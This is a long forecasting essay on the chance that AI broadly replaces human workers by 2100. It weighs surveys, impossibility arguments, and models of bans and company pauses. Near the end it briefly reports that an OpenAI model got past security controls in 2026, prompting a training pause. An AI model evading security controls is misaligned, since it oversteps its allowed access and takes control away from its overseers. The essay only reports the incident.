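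LEAP's question also covers only non-physical work. The previous section's illustration used an 85% chance that robots would follow in time once AI could do nearly all desk work. Applying that to LEAP's 80% gives 68% for AI that can do both desk and physical work. The true adjustment may be smaller, because broad substitution requires less skill than LEAP's AGI and might need only limited help from robots.

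Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can register and forecast, expect the "first general AI system" in the early 2030s. To qualify, a single system must pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to detect a machine, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. The criteria set no limit on cost and don't test performance in individual occupations, so a system could meet them long before it could replace a nurse or an electrician. The forecast implies a high probability that a system meets these criteria by 2100, but meeting them is easier than broadly substituting for human workers.

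| Forecast | Event | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every task | A little under 80% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | Just over 50% |
| Adamczewski's combination, 2023 data | The two events above, equally weighted | A little under 80% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | About 75% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | About 85% |
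| LEAP experts and superforecasters, 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 80% |

### The dispute over LEAP's first wave

In its first wave, in summer 2025, LEAP described scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked experts what share of the panel would say that reality most closely matched each one. The average expert's answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%. The institute's report originally presented this as experts giving rapid progress a 23% chance. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, including the user titotal, objected. According to an update in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute changed page 32 of the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose that scenario.

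The two readings can differ widely. One forecaster might be certain that progress will be moderate, but expect 23% of her colleagues to choose "rapid" because they are easily impressed. Her expected share is 23%, although she gives rapid progress no chance. Another forecaster might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel chooses "rapid", and otherwise expect nobody to. Her expected share is also 23%, but it matches the probability she gives to rapid progress. We can't tell from the average answer how many experts reasoned in each way.

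The 2026 question on AGI doesn't have this problem, because its answers are probabilities of a majority rather than expected shares of the panel. Anyone who still quotes the 23% from the first version of the report as the chance of rapid progress is making the same error.

### Who answers

The response rate to the AI Impacts survey fell from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argues that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey and would have answered it differently. In the comments on *2022 AI expert survey results*, one of the survey's organisers replied to a similar question about the previous round that they had no data on selection bias and couldn't think of a good way to measure it.

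AI Impacts did more to address nonresponse bias in its 2023 survey. It offered each respondent $50, described the subject in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", and looked up the backgrounds of many people who hadn't replied. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, reports that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit because they objected to the questions. She also cites an analysis of 199 other surveys, which suggests that a response rate of around 10% is normal when more than 20,000 people are invited.

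Her strongest evidence comes from a different part of the survey, where respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median risk of human extinction or a similar outcome as everyone else. This makes it unlikely that the survey's well-known extinction figures are due to worried researchers, but it doesn't show that the two groups would give the same dates for HLMI.

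A low response rate biases a survey's results only if the people who reply hold different views from those who don't, but the bias can then be large. Suppose the 10% who replied in 2024 give FAOL a 50% chance by 2100 on average, and the 90% who didn't reply would have said 40%. The average for everyone surveyed would then be 41%, so the published figure would be 9 percentage points too high.

Correcting for the known gaps in the survey samples would probably move most forecasts earlier than the published dates. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expect HLMI sooner than others, but were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to take part. Portfolio notes that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. These staff see the best systems first, but their careers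 and shares depend on AI succeeding. Senior people were also less likely to reply. AI Impacts found that researchers with more than 1,000 citations took part at 69% of the usual rate.

Selection bias could plausibly shift the survey estimate for 2100 by several percentage points in either direction, while changing the wording of the question shifts it by 20 to 55 points. Most of the uncertainty would therefore remain even if a survey with the same questions were perfectly representative.

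### How earlier forecasts turned out

We can't yet check forecasts for 2100, but we can see how forecasters have revised their dates. Zhang and colleagues asked people who had answered the HLMI question in 2016 the same question three years later. Their pooled 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076. In the AI Impacts survey, the date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The 50% date can move by more than a decade in either direction within three years, so it isn't a precise estimate.

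Nearly all the recent revisions have been toward earlier dates or larger effects. Researchers moved their HLMI date earlier in 2023 and again in 2024. LEAP panellists who took part in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 also raised their forecasts of AI's effect on society by 2040, and superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much as experts did. Forecasters who had fully taken in the evidence should be about as likely to revise in one direction as the other, so a run of revisions like this suggests that they have been reacting too slowly to new evidence.

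Forecasts of specific achievements have a mixed record. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks that appeared in both the 2016 survey and the later ones. Respondents in the later surveys gave later dates for 15 of them than the 2016 respondents had, even though the forecast date for HLMI moved earlier.

When forecasters have been clearly wrong lately, they have mostly underestimated AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. In spring 2026, LEAP asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year, when the longest so far was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR measured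 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The same experts gave a 50% chance that AI would reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030. Going from 1.5 hours to eight by then would take about 2.4 doublings, or one roughly every 20 months. METR's chart showed one about every four months, so the experts were forecasting a sharp slowdown, which may still come. Superforecasters expected the same milestone in 2028.

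### From next year to 2100

Giving the most weight to whoever has forecast AI best so far helps less than one would hope. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that, in a survey about AI in 2025, people who expected HLMI after 2030 did very slightly better than people who expected it by 2030, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The likelihood ratio between the two views was close to 1, so a year of results gave almost no reason to prefer either.

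This isn't surprising, because people can agree about the next few benchmark scores and disagree about what follows from them. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, who has argued publicly that AGI is decades away. Suppose two forecasters both expect time horizons to double every four months until the end of 2027. One thinks the gains will continue until AI can do nearly every job, while the other thinks they won't extend beyond work whose results a computer program can check. Until the gains reach that limit, the two will have identical forecasting records.

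Good short-range forecasters also owe much of their skill to feedback. They make hundreds of forecasts, find out within months which were right, and adjust. A superforecaster whose 80% forecasts come true four times in five has earned trust on similar questions. Nobody has a comparable record with 75-year forecasts, and the skills may not carry over to them. Forecasting next year's best model mostly means extending a trend and allowing for delays. A forecast for 2100 depends on whether the trend ends and, if it does, whether someone finds another way to make progress in the remaining decades.

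A good record is still useful evidence that a forecaster takes evidence seriously and doesn't say 99% when she means "probably", and these habits matter however far ahead she is forecasting. But LEAP's panellists had seen most of the evidence in the previous two sections, including METR's chart, so their 80% partly reflects the same evidence. For someone who has already worked through it and arrived at 60% to 67%, the panels are a reason to raise that estimate by a few points at most. The AI Impacts data give hardly any reason to change it, since a plain average of the HLMI and FAOL curves is a little over 60%.

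## Weighing the arguments that it cannot be built by 2100

The evidence so far supports a probability of about 60% to 67% that someone builds AI that can broadly substitute for human workers by 2100. Some scientists and philosophers think this is far too high, but some of their objections matter more than others over so long a period. If such AI is mathematically impossible, the probability is zero. If today's methods can't produce it, researchers still have 74 years to find others. If progress is slow, it would arrive later, but the probability that it arrives this century may hardly change.

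A forecaster who isn't sure whether an impossibility argument is sound can weight it by the probability that it is. Suppose she would otherwise put the chance of arrival by 2100 at 65%, and she thinks the argument has a 5% chance of being right. Her new estimate is 0.95 × 65%, or about 62%. To get down to 20%, she would have to give the argument a nearly 70% chance of being right.

### The argument from complex systems

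Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith have made the best-known case that AGI is impossible. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), the second edition of their book, they hold that the obstacle is mathematical, so faster computers won't remove it. The computer scientist William Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, reconstructs their reasoning in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). In outline, it runs:

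1. AI works by applying mathematical models to the functions of the brain.
2. The brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
4. Nobody can model a complex system mathematically well enough to predict its behaviour.
5. Therefore nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

A complex system, in the technical sense used here, changes its parts and boundaries over time, and its parts interact in ways that depend on what they are. Several physical forces act in it at once, a supply of energy keeps it from reaching equilibrium, and its behaviour depends on its surroundings. It is chaotic, so small differences grow into large ones. It is also non-ergodic, so averages over many cases can be a poor guide to what happens in one case over time.

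*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) illustrates the last property with a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins and loses equally often loses about 5% a round, because a win and a loss together leave her with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what she had. After 100 rounds, the average has grown about 130-fold, while the typical player has 0.5% of her original money left.

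They think machine learning fails because of the same property. A developer trains a model to make few errors on a sample of data, and the mathematical guarantee that it will do well on new data holds only if the new data come from the same distribution. People keep encountering situations outside any distribution that anyone has sampled, so good results in training don't guarantee good performance later. They argue that this problem remains even though a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. That theorem shows only that suitable settings for the network exist, not that training will find them, and it assumes a fixed function over a fixed range of inputs.

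### Where the argument falls short

Rapaport's main objection is to the fourth step. Landgrebe and Smith claim a mathematical impossibility, like that of writing a program that can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, but they give no proof. They show that no *known* method can model complex systems completely, and then cite physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg for the view that no better method will be found. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith says that it would take a revolution in mathematics more important than the invention of calculus. That would be very hard to achieve in 74 years, but it isn't logically impossible.

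The third step seems weaker still. An employer who wants the accounts done doesn't need a copy of an accountant's brain. Rapaport points out that human abilities cover a wide range and that a machine only has to fall within it. People drive imperfectly, so a self-driving car needs to be about as safe as they are, without any proof that it will never crash. Landgrebe and Smith deny that they are asking for perfection. Their test is whether a machine can respond suitably to a new situation without preparation, as people do. This is a better test, but we would have to find out by experiment whether machines can pass it.

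The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) makes two further objections in a review for the journal *Dialectica*. He first questions what it means for people to cope with complex systems. Our best tools for coping with hurricanes are computer models, which are only approximate. If using them counts as coping, then approximate models are enough for machines too; otherwise, people can't cope either, and machines don't need to in order to match them. Second, he distinguishes copying a particular system from building another of the same type. Nobody can predict to the minute when a given hurricane will reach land, but meteorologists can simulate hurricanes that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, being unable to copy a particular person's brain would not rule out building something else with human-level intelligence.

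Landgrebe and Smith already accept part of this in *Why machines do not understand* (2023), where they allow that computers can partially emulate complex systems, as in weather forecasting. Whether broad substitution is possible then depends on how good a partial emulation has to be before an employer would pay for it, which their mathematics doesn't address.

In their 2026 paper, they predict that tests with constantly renewed material that developers can't train for will show that machines can't handle anything absent from their training data. They cite flaws and leaked answers in a popular programming benchmark as signs that developers have been improving their models' test scores rather than their ability to do the work. But they concede that flawed tests don't prove their thesis, and that models continue to make "measurable, if more modest" progress on tests that guard against leaks.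 If that progress stopped for a decade despite much more computation, their argument would deserve more weight. An AI that spent a year in an unfamiliar workplace and dealt with its surprises about as well as the staff would nearly refute it.

Giving the argument more than about a 5% chance of being sound would be hard to justify, since Davidson's central estimate of the chance that AGI is impossible, for any reason, is 10%.

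### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

A separate argument comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that building human-like AI by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the work grows so fast that no realistic computer could solve large cases.

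They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. She has to find a program below a certain size that picks a suitable human behaviour slightly more often than chance would, and she needs only a non-negligible chance of finding one. They argue that if her task is intractable under such generous conditions, it must be at least as hard for real engineers.

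The proof connects her task to a problem that an earlier theorem showed to be intractable. The input to that problem is a set of example strings of ones and zeros, each labelled yes or no. It is guaranteed that either a small, fast program can predict every label or no small program can do noticeably better than guessing, and the problem is to determine which is true.

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that always worked. We could run it on the labelled strings and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat guessing, a perfect program must exist, and if none did after enough attempts, no perfect program exists. Her method would therefore solve the intractable problem quickly, which is impossible, so she can't have such a method.

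Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the proof requires the method to work on *any* distribution from which a computer can quickly draw examples. Human behaviour is one particular distribution with a great deal of structure. For example, chess players follow the rules of chess, and people mostly write grammatical sentences. So a method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on the artificial strings in the proof.

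Guerzhoy shows that the same reasoning would rule out things that computers can already do. With "the labels on a set of photographs" in place of "human behaviour", the proof would imply that it is intractable to learn to sort the photographs, which neural networks have done since 2012, or even to tell bright images from dark ones. The proof establishes only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known for decades.

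Repairing the argument would take a mathematical definition of the distribution of human behaviour and a proof that this particular distribution is too hard to learn. The proof would also have to account for the built-in assumptions that make some learning methods much better than others at certain kinds of data. One could look for parts of human behaviour that no method could learn. For example, someone who encodes messages with a secret random key produces text that nobody can predict without the key. But a machine doesn't need to predict that text to do the person's job.

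Van Rooij and colleagues anticipate the objection that today's AI looks more capable than their theorem allows. They reply that it looks human-like only because people don't test it critically enough, and that it is still wrong in an enormous number of situations. That may be true, but the theorem's standard for matching human behaviour is only slightly better than chance, and language models predict the next word of unfamiliar human writing far better than chance. It is hard to see how they could do this if the theorem applies to real human behaviour.

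Even if someone repaired the proof, it would matter less for 2100 than it seems. The paper accepts that human-like AI is possible in principle, and its forecast covers "the next few decades or so". The proof is also about reproducing human behaviour from examples, but an AI can learn some kinds of work by trial and error. As it stands, the proof supports at most a 1% chance that broad substitution won't arrive this century. A valid proof about human work itself could support a much higher chance.

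### What the human brain proves

The usual reply to any argument that such AI is impossible is that the human brain shows a physical system can do what broad substitution requires. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and by a person's early twenties it can learn almost any job.

A more ambitious version of this reply is that a *computer* could do it. The brain is a finite physical system that follows physical laws, and according to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a universal computer can simulate any such system. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. They add that using it would require the equations and starting state of about 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody can measure. They also argue that a perfect simulation of one brain would only reproduce one life, and nobody would learn from it how to deal with an unpredictable world.

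Their second answer is a good reason not to expect anyone to simulate a brain particle by particle. But their third seems to miss the point, because an employer would want a simulated person who could do a job as well as the original. They also insist that they are materialists who see nothing supernatural in the mind, so they have to explain why evolution could produce general intelligence without a mathematical model of it while engineers can't. Engineers already train neural networks without a full theory of the result, and they often can't explain how a model does what it does.

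So the brain is strong evidence that such AI is possible, but weak evidence about whether engineers will succeed by 2100. The sun is proof that nuclear fusion can release energy, yet after more than 70 years of research no fusion power station sells electricity. Birds were good evidence that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and people eventually achieved it with aeroplanes that don't flap their wings. We can't tell from the brain whether AI will turn out like fusion or like flight, or whether a digital computer could do the work at a price employers would pay.

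Evolution also had far more time. Cotra estimates that our ancestors' nervous systems performed about 10^41 FLOP in total, which is more than anyone expects to be able to afford soon. Engineers may need much less, since they can aim at a goal and copy what works, but the brain's existence doesn't guarantee that. It does justify putting the probability that such AI is impossible in principle at only a few per cent. The probability that the engineering takes longer than 74 years is separate and much higher.

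### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued for years that language models won't reach human-level intelligence. He believes machines can reach it by another route, which he described in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022).

One of his arguments is that errors compound in text as they do in a job with many steps. A language model writes one small piece at a time, and if each piece has a fixed chance of introducing an error the model can't recover from, long answers will nearly always be wrong. But models sometimes correct their mistakes, and the length of the tasks they can complete has grown quickly, so the assumption of a fixed rate of unrecoverable errors looks wrong.

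His argument about data has held up better. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, roughly 10^14 bytes have reached the child's brain through the eyes alone. The text used to train a large language model contains about as much data, and would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. The child learns by sight how objects fall, break and fit together, which people seldom write down because everyone knows it.

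LeCun wants to build systems around a "world model", which predicts what would happen after each possible action. The system would predict the important features of a scene rather than every pixel, then plan by comparing the predicted results. This might work much better than predicting words for a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen.

LeCun's argument doesn't support a low probability for 2100, because he expects his alternative, world models, to work. In 2024 he said that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, and could take much longer. Someone who accepts his whole view might give a 10% to 15% chance that it doesn't arrive this century. Someone who accepts only his criticism of language models, and sees no promising replacement, could reasonably give a higher chance of that. If robots based on language models learned to do a wide range of housework, that would count against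 his criticism. If both language models and world models stalled on the same physical tasks, there would be more reason to doubt that anyone has an approach that will work.

### Learning on the job

Employees get better at a job over months, but today's models mostly don't, because training ends before a customer uses them. A model can keep notes and reread them, but its parameters stay the same, so it starts each new task with roughly the same skill.

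In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone with a different pupil for every attempt. The teacher writes down what the last pupil did wrong, and the next pupil reads the notes and tries to play, but no notes would be good enough. Retraining the model after each mistake isn't a simple solution either, because neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, a problem researchers described as early as 1989.

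AI probably won't replace most workers unless it can learn on the job, since much of an experienced employee's value is in what she has learned about a particular firm. But this is a well-defined problem with obvious commercial value, and human brains show that it can be solved. Patel himself gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as people do. On its own, this problem might justify a 5% to 10% chance that broad substitution doesn't come by 2100. Most of that chance would disappear if a model made fewer mistakes each month in the same job, without forgetting its earlier skills or needing its developer's help.

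### Skills that nobody has written down

Much of what workers know is tacit, meaning they can use it but can't fully explain it. A plumber can feel when a joint is about to strip, and a nurse may notice that a patient looks worse before any instrument registers a change. Landgrebe and Smith claim that machines can't acquire this practical intelligence because no suitable training data "could ever be made available" to them.

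That goes too far, because apprentices also learn tacit skills without a written description, by watching, trying and being corrected. A machine with cameras and touch sensors could practise too. A company running 10,000 robots for 20 hours a day would collect 73 million hours of practice in a year, equal to the total from 3,650 ten-year apprenticeships. At $20 per robot-hour, this would cost about $1.5 billion, which the largest companies could easily afford.

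It is much less clear whether practice on that scale would be enough. Robots currently need far more experience than people to learn the same thing, and a skill learned on one kind of tap may not carry over to another. Some experience is also slow to collect however many robots there are. It takes 20 years to find out whether a roof lasts 20 years, and hospitals won't let a machine practise freely on patients.

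Physical skills seem the best reason to expect that broad substitution could miss 2100 even if AI does nearly all desk work by mid-century. In that case, they could justify a 10% to 20% chance of missing 2100, consistent with the earlier illustration's 85% chance that robots follow in time. This estimate should fall if robots start to learn new manual jobs after a few days of practice, and rise if training on large collections of robot data barely improves how robots perform outside the places where companies gathered the data.

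### Allowing for new methods

Learning on the job, tacit skill and LeCun's world model could all require new ideas. Even if they do, the chance that AI still can't broadly substitute for human workers by 2100 depends on how many new ideas are needed and how often researchers find ideas that important.

Suppose present methods stall around 2035, and a new one has to appear by 2085 to leave 15 years for development. That gives researchers 50 years. If major breakthroughs arrive at random at some average rate, the chance of finding too few is:

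| Average rate of major breakthroughs | One needed | Two needed |
|---|---|---|
| One every 15 years | 4% | 15% |
| One every 30 years | 19% | 50% |
| One every 100 years | 61% | 91% |

The middle row roughly matches AI's history if we count only the most important advances, such as the training method for neural networks that became popular in 1986 and the success of large networks in 2012. If we also count smaller advances, the first row fits better. The field now has far more researchers and computing power than it had in most of those years, which should make breakthroughs more frequent, though the remaining ones may be harder.

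If present methods have an even chance of stalling, the middle row gives a 10% to 25% chance that such AI is not built by 2100 for this reason. To reach 80%, someone would have to be nearly sure that present methods will stall, and also think either that several separate ideas are missing or that breakthroughs of this kind happen about once a century. Few critics of language models have argued for either of the last two claims.

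### Slower adoption and slower progress

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise the work. Hospitals, banks and courts have good reasons to be at least as careful with AI.

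Most of this concerns adoption, so it belongs in the conditional growth belief and has no effect on the arrival probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make claims about capability. They think benchmarks give a misleading picture of real work, and that AI can learn many jobs only through use in the real world, where safety limits how fast it can learn. For example, a car completed a 132-mile desert course without a driver in 2005, but Waymo opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public only 15 years later, in one American city.

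If delays of this length occurred across the economy, they would rule out broad substitution in the 2030s but leave time for it by 2100, unless companies had to automate dangerous occupations one after another. If every dangerous occupation has its first convincing demonstration by 2060, even a 30-year delay would end by 2090.

They also expect people to spend more of their time directing and checking AI. If AI already does today's jobs well enough, this is new work and doesn't count against the claim that AI can broadly substitute for human workers. If people have to check because AI keeps making serious mistakes, it hasn't yet matched the quality of human work. The essay's claims about capability could support a 10% to 20% chance that such AI isn't built by 2100. They would support a higher chance if progress in other risky occupations proved much slower than it has been in driving.

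Ege Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) is more directly about what AI will be able to do. He doubts that AI can greatly speed up its own development through better software alone, because researchers also need computers and experiments to test their ideas. He expects the skills that evolution has refined the longest, such as perception, movement and pursuing a goal over a long period, to be the hardest to automate. He also thinks progress will slow when computing power can no longer grow at its recent rate.

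None of this makes Erdil sceptical that such AI will be built this century. In a 2023 debate, he gave even odds that AI would be able to do nearly all remote jobs within about 40 years, and by 2025 he had moved that date to around 2045. He also co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

If the chance of success is the same every year, a 50% chance by 2045 implies a 7% chance of failure by 2100, and a 50% chance by 2065 implies 27%. If each year of failure lowers the chance for the next, as in Davidson's model, the chances of failure are 21% and 35%. They rise somewhat when robots are included, because Erdil's dates are for remote work. Even the later of his two dates is therefore compatible with about a 60% chance that such AI is built by 2100. His case would be stronger if AI took over most routine research and models still improved no faster, and weaker if progress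 sped up without a matching rise in computing power.

The percentages for all these arguments shouldn't be added up, because the arguments overlap. The same missing idea could explain why AI doesn't learn on the job and why robots are clumsy, and slow growth in computing would delay the solution to both. The estimate of 60% to 67% also already includes a 33% to 40% chance of failure, partly because of weak results on judgement and physical work. The impossibility arguments lower the estimate by two or three percentage points at most. The other arguments are better reasons to keep the estimate from rising above two thirds than to lower it below 60%.

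## Allowing for bans, wars and other interruptions

The estimate of 60% to 67% for broad substitution by 2100 comes mostly from evidence about what researchers can achieve if they keep working, but that work could be interrupted. Governments could ban it, a war could destroy the factories that make AI chips, a catastrophe could leave too few people able to build computers, or investors could lose interest. Some of these would only delay such AI, and with 74 years to go, most delays would change the probability very little.

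### Delay and prevention

In the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP forecast, 25% of the probability of arrival this century falls by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. A delay of ten years across the whole forecast would move an arrival in 2045 to 2055, which is still this century, and would push only arrivals in the 2090s past 2100.

In the panel's forecast, 25% of arrivals come in the 35 years after 2065. If they are spread evenly, about 7% of all arrivals fall in the 2090s. If they become rarer as the century goes on, which seems more likely, the share is about 3%. The ten-year delay pushes these arrivals into the next century, which lowers the panel's 80% to between 74% and 78%. Only a delay of several decades would lower it much further.

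| Delay to every arrival | Share of arrivals moved past 2100 | An 80% chance by 2100 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3–7% | 74–78% |
| 35 years | 25% | 60% |
| 50 years | 50% | 40% |
| 61 years | 75% | 20% |

These figures assume the delay starts now. A ten-year stoppage that began in 2060 would make no difference if someone had built the AI in 2050. Developers might also make up some of the lost time, because chips and algorithms could keep improving during a ban on large training runs.

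### The yearly risk of a permanent halt

A permanent halt, meaning one that lasts until 2100, is a different matter. The usual way to model it is with a hazard rate, the probability that something happens in a given year if it hasn't happened before. If the hazard rate is h, the chance of a halt within n years is

1 − (1 − h)^n

If the chance of a permanent halt is 0.5% a year from the end of 2026, the cumulative chance is about 11% by 2050 (1 − 0.995^24) and about 31% by 2100 (1 − 0.995^74).

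A halt in 2080 can't prevent AI built in 2045, so the arrival probability should fall by less than the full 31%. LEAP's dates divide the arrivals into four equal groups, with middle years of about 2033, 2045, 2057 and 2082. The chances of a halt before those years are roughly 3%, 9%, 14% and 24%, which average about 13%. Reducing a 65% chance of arrival by that proportion gives 57%.

| Yearly chance of a permanent halt | Chance of a halt by 2050 | Chance of a halt by 2100 | Share of arrivals prevented | A 65% chance by 2100 becomes |
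|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 7% | 3% | 63% |
| 0.2% | 5% | 14% | 5% | 61% |
| 0.5% | 11% | 31% | 13% | 57% |
| 1% | 21% | 52% | 23% | 50% |

Someone who expects the AI early should make a smaller deduction. If the chance of being stopped is 0.5% a year, AI due in 2035 has about a 4% chance of being stopped before it is built, compared with 27% for AI due in 2090. But the yearly chance probably isn't constant. Governments have more reason to ban AI when it is close to replacing most workers than when it is decades away, so faster progress might also bring forward the risk of a ban.

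### Why a ban might fail

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, doubt that governments could keep a ban in force for several decades.

A ban would get harder to enforce over time, partly because training gets cheaper. At the cited rates for algorithms and hardware prices, the cost of training a model of fixed ability halves every 7 to 10 months. A model that costs $1 billion to train now would cost $1 million in six to nine years, and inspectors would have to watch thousands of firms and universities instead of a few large companies.

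A ban would slow these trends, because much of the progress comes from the companies it would stop. If algorithms stopped improving and only the price of computation kept halving every 2.5 years, the same thousandfold drop would take 25 years, which is still well within the century. Erdil and Besiroglu add that the human brain learns with no more energy and data than one person uses. If training AI ever took that little energy and data, they argue, enforcing a ban would be like keeping track of every child born in the world.

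The other reason is that a country could gain a lot by breaking the ban. AI that can do most jobs would be worth far more than any other recent invention, and it could give its owner a large military advantage. Governments would therefore be tempted to cheat, and to suspect each other of cheating even when nobody was.

Their main historical example is England, which tried to keep its industrial machinery to itself by banning the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers. People regularly smuggled out both, along with blueprints, from the 1780s to the 1840s. By then the policy looked futile, and the government repealed it.

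The smuggling of English machines is good evidence that valuable technology leaks, but it isn't a close comparison to a worldwide ban on building AI. English manufacturers were already using the machines, so there was plenty to smuggle, whereas under a worldwide ban there would be no finished AI to steal. England's policy was closer to an export control, which aims to keep a technology from rivals, than to an agreement that nobody will build it.

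### Why a ban might hold

The strongest practical argument for a ban is that few companies can make the hardware. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, mainly in Taiwan. A few governments could restrict the supply if they agreed to. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that training runs above about 10^27 FLOP need so much equipment that limits on them should be enforceable for some time.

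Nuclear power shows that public opposition can stop a technology with obvious economic value. Austria finished a nuclear power station in the 1970s but never started it, because voters rejected it in a 1978 referendum. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. But other countries, including China, kept building reactors. Nuclear power is therefore a poor model for preventing AI that can broadly substitute for human workers, since that would require every capable country to abstain.

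Human genetic modification comes closer to being banned worldwide. Dozens of countries forbid anyone to start a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo, and most scientists have respected the rule. But in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a court later sent him to prison. The prohibition has kept the practice very rare without preventing the first case, and a single case would be enough for AI that can broadly substitute for workers to have been built. A ban on AI could be easier to enforce in one respect, because training a leading model takes a data centre that is hard to hide, while editing an embryo takes only a small laboratory. But countries give up little by not editing embryos, so they have had less reason to break that rule than they would have to break a ban on AI.

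Erdil and Besiroglu think nuclear weapons are a better comparison for AI than nuclear power, because the incentives are more similar. Arms control has been imperfect, and the weapons have spread to nine countries. The comparison may even overstate a ban's chances of preventing AI, because the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came more than 20 years after the first bomb. The treaty has limited who owns the weapons, but nobody prevented their invention.

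To prevent such AI from being built this century, a ban also has to last until 2100. Suppose a worldwide ban has a 3% chance of collapsing in any given year. Its chance of surviving until 2100 is about 12% if it starts in 2030, 22% if it starts in 2050, and 40% if it starts in 2070. If there is a 1% chance each year that governments agree on such a ban, which seems high, the chance that they start one that lasts until 2100 is only about 0.1% in 2030 and 0.4% in 2070. Most of the arrival dates in LEAP's distribution fall in years when that chance is still low.

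### The pauses of 2026

Two of the leading AI companies voluntarily stopped work for a short time in autumn 2026. Before then, it was reasonable to doubt that any AI company would ever do so. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them got past security controls. It resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), after a pause of 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

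Anthropic then delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that Anthropic has held back the general release of new frontier models and the full internal use of one.

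Outsiders can't easily check any of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, in the newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original date and the new one, and that its latest products still came out in November. But the delay was probably real, because Anthropic's October filing for investors had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. A treaty would need better verification than this, especially between governments that don't trust each other.

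Competition explains why the pauses were so short. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that stops alone for two years would probably lose its lead without stopping the others. OpenAI said that even its September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

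The forecaster Eli Lifland models the effect of such measures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). His model implies that the six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. He estimates that a 14-day waiting period, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement to a model, would delay it by three and a half to five months.

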